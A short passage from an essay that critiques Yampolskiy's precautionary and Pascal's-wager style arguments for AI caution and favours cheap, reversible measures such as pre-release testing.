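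The precautionary principle has the same problem. The version Yampolskiy quotes requires measures against serious or irreversible harm even if the harm is unlikely and the evidence for its cause is weak. With no minimum probability, the principle would count against a moratorium as well as building AI. Its supporters can fix this by setting a minimum and comparing the harm from each option, but that is an expected-harm calculation, which needs at least a rough estimate of T. Yampolskiy also suggests multiplying even the tiniest probability by the infinite value of the universe, which repeats the mistake in Pascal's wager.

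The argument that one mistake would do more harm than the other therefore works best for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as testing systems before their release. A sceptic can support these without believing that the danger is large. A sceptic who opposes a moratorium may have compared the same two mistakes and concluded that the delay would do more harm, so they are not necessarily in denial.
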